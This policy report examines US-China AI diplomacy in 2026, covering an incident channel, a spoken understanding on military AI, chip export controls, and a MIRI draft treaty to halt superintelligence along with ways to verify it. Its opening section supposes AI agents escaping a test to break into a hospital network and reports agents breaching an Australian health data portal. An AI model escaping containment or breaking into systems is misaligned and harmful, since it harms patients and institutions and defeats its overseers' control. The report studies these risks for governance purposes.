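Both texts are unsigned summaries that each government issued for itself, with no procedure for ratification, so it is hard to read them as a treaty. Even if a court did, it could find only obligations to set up a channel and to exchange views.

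### What an incident channel does

Suppose AI agents built by an American company escape from a test and break into a Chinese hospital network. Officials in Beijing see an attack coming from American servers and must decide whether the US government ordered it. A channel between the two governments lets the Americans quickly say that it did not. A named office in Washington sends the warning, and its counterpart in Beijing receives it at any hour and passes it to the people who would decide on a response. The two offices can then exchange technical details that help stop the agents. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Bessent gave the same purpose in a November speech, which was to protect both countries from the risks and prevent misunderstandings between them.

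The example is plausible, since OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian health data portal in June 2026. According to the Chinese television report, OpenAI noticed the breach only during a review in August and told Australia by email on 10 September. A link between governments cannot prevent such delays, because the United States cannot warn China about an incident that the company has not found or has not reported.

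A government that knows one of its leading companies has lost control of an AI system may still prefer not to warn the other government, because a warning would reveal the loss of control and perhaps how it happened. The government receiving the warning has to decide whether to believe it, since a state that had launched a deliberate attack could blame runaway agents. The channel would be more useful if each side could examine some of the evidence behind a message, but that would require a further agreement.

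Neither text requires a government to send a warning, reply to one, investigate, or switch anything off. Berkowitz noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

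It is also uncertain whether the channel has begun to operate. Rudd said in the October television report that he understood that it had. A month later, Bessent was still describing it as something the two governments were establishing. Bessent's account deserves more weight because he is the responsible official.

### The nuclear hotline

Officials and journalists often compare the channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. Chris Lehane of OpenAI makes the same comparison in the Chinese television report, calling it a practical, basic mechanism to get the two countries to communicate.

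During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev took hours to arrive, though either man might have had to act within minutes. In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum in Geneva to set up a direct link, which opened that August. It became known as the red telephone, although it was a teleprinter link.

The memorandum did not limit how many weapons either side could have. The Soviet stockpile roughly tripled between 1963 and 1972, when the two countries first agreed to limit their strategic missiles. A treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space was signed in August 1963, but it came out of separate negotiations that had begun in the 1950s. The same crisis helped advance both the hotline and the treaty. The hotline therefore shows that a communication link can come before limits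 on weapons, but it gives little reason to think that the link causes them.

Its text was nonetheless more demanding than the one on AI. Each government committed to delivering any message promptly to its leader, and an annex specified the cables and equipment. The duty to use the link came in 1971, when the two countries agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could risk starting a war. An AI agreement could copy that clause almost word for word, with a definition of the incidents that count. It would give both states a duty without limiting how fast they develop AI.

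China's record with crisis links is a reason for caution. The American and Chinese defence ministries agreed on a direct telephone line in 2008. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China declined the US defence secretary's request for a call with his counterpart. The two militaries promised in September 2026 to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". If the memorandum includes a duty to answer calls, it could help more in an AI emergency than the AI channel.

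### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke recounts in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) gives the phrase as "minimum guardrails" and reports that the two men discussed superintelligence without defining it. On the same visit, Trump repeated his opposition to global regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Guardrails agreed between two countries would not contradict that opposition, but nobody has said what they would prevent.

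In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The account presents this as Xi's statement, not as an agreement, and does not mention guardrails or military AI.

The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He counted the agreement among the trip's major achievements. No written statement released after the talks mentioned it, Voice of America reported that month in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

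Bessent's wording leaves the scope unclear, because he referred first to any military decision, then to "major military actions", and later to launching a major military operation. A drone that picks and attacks a single vehicle would violate the first version but probably not the other two.

His version covers far more than nuclear weapons, but it is also weaker than the Lima sentence in one respect. In Lima the two presidents spoke of human control over a decision, whereas he spoke of people being "involved", which could mean only pressing a button that the software recommends. Human checks sometimes work when the person does more than approve a recommendation. Just before American forces were to board the merchant ship that a military chatbot had misidentified, an officer looked again at the intelligence and discovered that AI had helped to write it.

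The understanding would probably change little for either military. A 2023 Pentagon directive already required commanders to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of early 2026, which aims for an "AI-first" force, could go ahead as long as people still authorised the large operations. China calls for human control in most of its papers on the subject. Neither government has explained how the arrangement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

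Bessent may well have described the conversation accurately, since leaders often agree on things their officials do not write down. But American officials had also said that China agreed to the name "super intelligence" and to leaving AI where it is, and the Chinese texts support neither claim. Until Beijing publishes a matching sentence, as it did after Lima, the military understanding remains only an American account of China's position.

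### The session promised for November

The dialogue met at least once, in New York in September, and that round produced the agreement on an incident channel. Both governments had promised to meet again in November, but it is unclear whether they did. EconoTimes still described the session as due on 17 November, and neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor AsiaOne's report of Bessent's interview mentions one. On 23 November the Brookings Institution held an online discussion, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), about how the two countries were taking the dialogue and the channel forward.

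The two governments promised only an "exchange" in the summit texts, so either could count the presidents' own conversation as the November session. If officials met separately, the meeting appears to have produced no public text. The next opportunity for talks is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time in 2026.

### Chips as a bargaining issue

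China has linked AI talks to American chip controls since the Geneva session. The Biden administration said beforehand that the controls were not up for negotiation. Roytburg lists looser controls among Xi's main requests for the Washington summit. ChinaTechNews' *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) reports that a two-month extension of the trade truce left technology restrictions, tariffs and rare earths for the next round of talks.

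On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said that the H200, one of Nvidia's second-tier AI chips, remained the best that China could buy under licence.

Chip export controls are the most valuable thing the United States could trade for a treaty that limits AI. China is short of computing power and might accept inspections or a training cap in return for a secure supply of chips. But Dario Amodei and others who favour a slowdown want to keep the controls to protect the American lead. If the United States allowed the sales first, China could use the chips to catch up and then refuse the limits. A deal would have to release chips in stages as inspectors confirmed that China was complying, and those inspectors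 do not yet exist.

The chips may also be worth less as a concession than they were. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s while it tried to build its own supply, though he thought China was probably many years behind. Beijing may be accepting less computing power now so that the United States has less leverage over it later. The longer China does this, the less the United States can ask for in exchange for chips.

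Bessent also insisted that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition". Keeping AI safety separate from competition could help a narrow safety agreement survive a trade dispute. It also means Washington is not offering chips in return for limits on AI. The separation is incomplete because Bessent and He handle both trade and AI. A breakdown over tariffs could easily end the AI dialogue too.

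### A first step or a substitute

Supporters of the talks have modest expectations. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told ABC News before the Washington summit that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible and was not needed yet. Sacks said the presidents only had to "create political space" by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries. The presidents did so in writing within ten days. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the working groups because the groups could keep disputes from escalating.

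A further, practical argument for starting this way is that officials who handle real incidents together would learn which warnings the other side believes and what evidence it will share. They would need that knowledge for any inspection system for frontier AI. The Trump administration has accepted a standing arrangement on AI with China, its main rival, even though it rejects global governance of AI at the UN.

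The argument that the talks are a substitute for limits is that they have required little of either government. Each president got what he wanted in Washington. Trump avoided new rules, and Xi got to present China as the responsible power. Neither had to ask anything of his country's AI companies. The two governments had also agreed in 2023 to talk about AI risks, but they met once and stopped. In 2026, with far more capable models and after a summer of serious incidents, they agreed to exchange views again.

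In his requests to the Security Council that September, Amodei put small agreements such as the ban on biological weapons first, verification second and a global alert system last. The United States and China have started with the alert system and have announced no work on the other two.

The evidence so far favours the sceptics, at least on limits. Since September the governments have added a spoken understanding on military AI and tighter chip controls, but have not published a definition of an incident. However, the arrangement is only ten weeks old, and the Soviet and American governments took eight years after setting up a hotline to agree on a duty to use it. A written duty to report serious AI incidents would be a much stronger sign of intent than another meeting, because each government would first have to make its own companies report to it.

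## A full draft treaty compared with the stated positions

The incident channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026 requires almost nothing of either government, while a draft treaty published ten months earlier would require both to stop building more capable AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes, in fifteen articles, a coalition led by the two countries that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The draft was written by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. They accept that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet, and they call their numbers guesses that negotiators should revise. But the draft specifies duties that most official speeches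 leave vague.

### Limits on training and chips

The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. It would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations (a one followed by 24 zeros) and any further training of an existing model that takes more than 10^23. The EU's AI Act adds duties rather than a ban, and only above 10^25. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations, so some models in public use already exceeded the proposed limit. People could keep using those models. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained.

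To train a model with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, a developer would have to show its training code and data to the coalition's technical body, use only approved techniques, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Either country's inspectors could refuse, so a Chinese official could stop OpenAI from training a fairly small model in Texas, and an American official could do the same to DeepSeek in China.

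Governments would have 120 days to register every cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, Nvidia chips widely used for AI, and to move them into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep their chips, and most large data centres could stay where they are. Cheating with a cluster just under the limit would be slow, because 16 H100s running at half their theoretical speed take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

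### Research, inspections and the use of force

The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, allow training across many scattered sites, or improve AI chips. Research on specific uses, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. The paper cites an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and its developer would no longer have to report it.

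At declared sites, the technical body could use resident inspectors, cameras and power measurements to check what the chips were doing. Chips it could not check would have to be off. A government that suspected a hidden site could request a "challenge inspection", and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours of approval.

That approval is a weak point because it requires consensus in an executive council whose only initial members are the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection of itself. Each could still rely on its own satellites and spies. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this procedure, gives the inspected state no right to refuse, but no government has ever requested such an inspection under it.

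If a state broke the rules, the council could demand that it give up chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage or bomb facilities if it had credible evidence that they were being used to build superintelligence. Members would promise not to treat a proportionate attack as a provocation. This would apply to attacks on members as well as outsiders, so the United States would be agreeing in advance that China could strike an American data centre under these conditions. The council would review the attack afterwards.

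A state could leave on 12 months' notice, but only after giving up or disabling its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) found no precedent for such strict exit terms. It considers START, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty, perhaps the closest parallel, but START lets a party leave on six months' notice with its remaining weapons.

Unlike the NPT, the draft sets the same limits for the leading states as for everyone else, although only the United States and China would start with a veto. Scher and colleagues concede that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI" and would forgo useful AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. The U.S. government might have to compensate owners whose chips it took, and it is unsettled whether the Constitution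 allows it to keep privately produced research secret.

### The duties and the public record

The table compares the draft's main duties with each government's general statements and policies on AI, since neither is known to have replied to the draft. "No known position" does not mean that a government has refused a duty, and officials may have addressed it somewhere less prominent than the main speeches and policy papers.

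| Duty in the draft | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Stop training above 10^24 operations | Refused in general terms: Trump rejects global regulation and a slowdown | No known position: leaders call for human control, but their main speeches mention no cap |
| Declare large chip clusters and admit foreign inspectors | Refused for global bodies; no known position on mutual inspections with China | No known position on AI sites; admits inspectors to chemical plants and some nuclear sites |
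| Let the coalition track chip production and sales | No known position; wants to track chips that it exports | No known position; opposes American chip controls |
| Ban research that advances general AI | No known position; policy favours faster innovation | No known position; requires ethics reviews of some projects at home |
| Answer another government's concerns within five days | Accepted in part: agreed to an AI incident channel, without a duty to reply | Accepted in part, on the same terms |
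| Accept sanctions or force after a violation | No known position | No known position; opposes "unilateral coercive measures" in general |
| Make companies stop frontier work and disclose training code and data | No federal law does this; some states require safety frameworks and incident reports | Requires tests and filing for public AI services, but exempts models used only internally |

The last row would change the frontier companies most. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) gives OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of companies that would have to stop frontier research but could keep offering their existing models. Both companies have opposed a halt. They have been more open to outside inspection, but neither is known to have offered Chinese officials a veto over its training runs. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thinks he would support a pause if every other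 major company joined.

### What inspectors could see

Large data centres are the easiest part of an agreement to check. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that outsiders can still detect most sites with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, if nobody is trying to hide them. Such a site uses about 10 megawatts of electricity and needs cooling towers that look out of place on a building of its size. In one test, software searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and none of the smaller ones.

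Smaller sites are harder to detect. A site with 1,000 H100s has cooling units like those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. Deliberate concealment makes detection even harder, and Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

The draft treaty requires governments to find clusters about 600 times smaller than those satellites can reliably spot, which is a serious problem. By the draft's own figures, a hidden site with 1,000 H100s could reach the 10^24 ceiling in 12 days. The draft relies on sales records, compulsory reporting, police and whistleblowers to find the smaller clusters. These methods should work fairly well when a company is hiding chips from its own government, but less well when the government itself is hiding them.

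New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the specialised memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced chip-making machines. China does not recognise Taiwan as a state, which complicates inspections there. The draft suggests copying the arrangement under which Taiwan admits IAEA inspectors without being a party to the NPT.

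Chips already in use are harder to account for. The research group Epoch AI traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that roughly a million might remain unaccounted for.

### Algorithms and copied models

Research would be harder to monitor than chips. According to a study that Scher cites, about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing power to develop than eight H100 chips provide. He calls clusters of that size "effectively undetectable". However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so frontier researchers eventually need bigger tests, which inspectors are more likely to notice.

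Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with a research ban, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, auditors inside companies and AI tools that review code. Some are not ready to use. Many involve monitoring people, which is more intrusive than counting chips but may be feasible because perhaps only tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Monitoring them becomes less effective as AI systems do more of the research, because anyone with a copy of a capable model can run it in secret.

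Governments also cannot recall model weights already published, such as those of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The draft would let people keep running existing models and limit only their further training. In 2025 the paper proposing it treated this as acceptable because existing models did not seem capable of advancing AI research much on their own. That assumption is much weaker at the end of 2026, when AI does a growing share of research at the leading companies. The paper warned that if models could substantially automate AI development, controls would have to cover running them as well as training them.

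### Which methods are ready

On-site inspection is the most mature method. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as usable now, though it requires a large staff and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The strictest form of auditing, which combines surprise visits with hardware tests and constant monitoring for deception, is not yet feasible.

Remote checks need more work. The draft cites an estimate that chips with built-in monitoring able to withstand a hostile government were two to five years away. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the electric current drawn by an Nvidia H200, including periods when the experimenter hid training within ordinary use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a record of the data entering and leaving a cluster. Such a record would give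 inspectors evidence of how a company used its chips, but they would still have to work out whether that use broke a rule.

### Whether weak verification explains the refusals

Governments have several reasons to refuse a cap, and weak verification is probably not the main one at present. Trump has mainly cited growth and the US lead over China, while China has complained about confrontation and being denied technology. The United States also voted against a UN scientific panel that set no limits requiring verification.

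*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that governments could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement, even very soon, but only with "substantial political will" and some cooperation from the countries being monitored. Koopmanschap and Barten examined only technical feasibility, but they note that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may prevent enforcement before technical limits do.

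States have also accepted limits they could not fully check, such as those in the Biological Weapons Convention. The 1963 nuclear test ban treaty left out underground tests because they were hard to detect, so weak verification narrowed that agreement but did not prevent it.

Verification would matter much more if the United States and China started to want a cap. A secret AI project might give one side a decisive advantage, which is a stronger reason for distrust than a few hidden warheads would be.

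### Critics who think a halt unwise

Some critics would oppose a halt even if governments could agree on one. After a public statement in October 2025 called for a ban on superintelligence, the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argued that a moratorium would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China" (quoted in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, 2026). It was criticising a halt by the United States alone, so its point about China is much weaker against a treaty that also binds China. The other two objections apply fully to the MIRI draft, which would create a large inspectorate and ban whole areas of research.

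Other critics want an agreement with China but think the draft treaty stops AI too early. Their main alternative is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project. As *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes it, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Supporters argue that stronger models, kept under control, could help solve the safety problem, and that a research ban would slow that work. They also doubt that a halt could last for decades without a government pulling out.

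Scher and colleagues reply that the first models able to do such safety research might not be trustworthy. They accept that a pause of about five years could reduce the risk substantially, but say it might not be enough and that governments could end a longer pause early. Plan A could also become more vulnerable to cheating over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* shows that if computing power keeps growing during a pause, a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier sooner.

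The treaty's drafters answer the charge that it would help authoritarian governments by arguing that the present course is worse, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They defend the clause on military force as a deterrent and argue that written conditions make misuse less likely. How convincing these replies are depends heavily on how likely one thinks extinction is. The drafters assume a 10% chance, which would justify extreme measures. Someone who thought the chance was one in a million could reasonably see a greater danger in a treaty that lets nuclear powers bomb each other's data centres.

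### Milder duties

MIRI does not expect governments to accept the whole draft treaty at once. Its *Summary* (2026) describes a gradual path that begins with a joint pledge by the United States and China not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two countries would then set up secure channels, tell each other about their most important AI systems, and give notice of major training runs. Limits on training would come later.

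Mutual incident reporting is the closest of these milder duties to existing positions. With a channel agreed and companies already reporting to regulators in California and the EU, the treaty would only need to require each government to pass the reports on. This would avoid Trump's main objection and fit China's calls for early warning and emergency response.

Advance notice of large training runs would be a bigger step, since it would reveal something about a company's plans. The United States has a precedent in Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers to tell the government about training above 10^26 operations until Trump revoked it. Neither the United States nor China is known to have offered the other such notice. Red lines agreed by Chinese and Western scientists, such as a ban on AI that copies itself without human approval, would address the dangers more directly.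 But governments have not adopted them, and a copied file would be much harder for inspectors to detect than a large data centre.

Governments could also set a higher cap. Koopmanschap and Barten list two proposals that would ban training only above 10^27 operations, a thousand times the MIRI limit. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could reach 10^24 operations in just over a day but would need more than three years to reach 10^27. The higher cap would therefore be much easier to verify, but it would allow models far larger than the MIRI draft treats as safe.

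Governments could use export controls to try out some of the inspections. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests remote video tours of data centres, among other checks, to confirm that exported chips are where the buyer says they are. If governments later used the same methods to monitor a reciprocal AI agreement, the United States would also have to let China check on chips in US territory.
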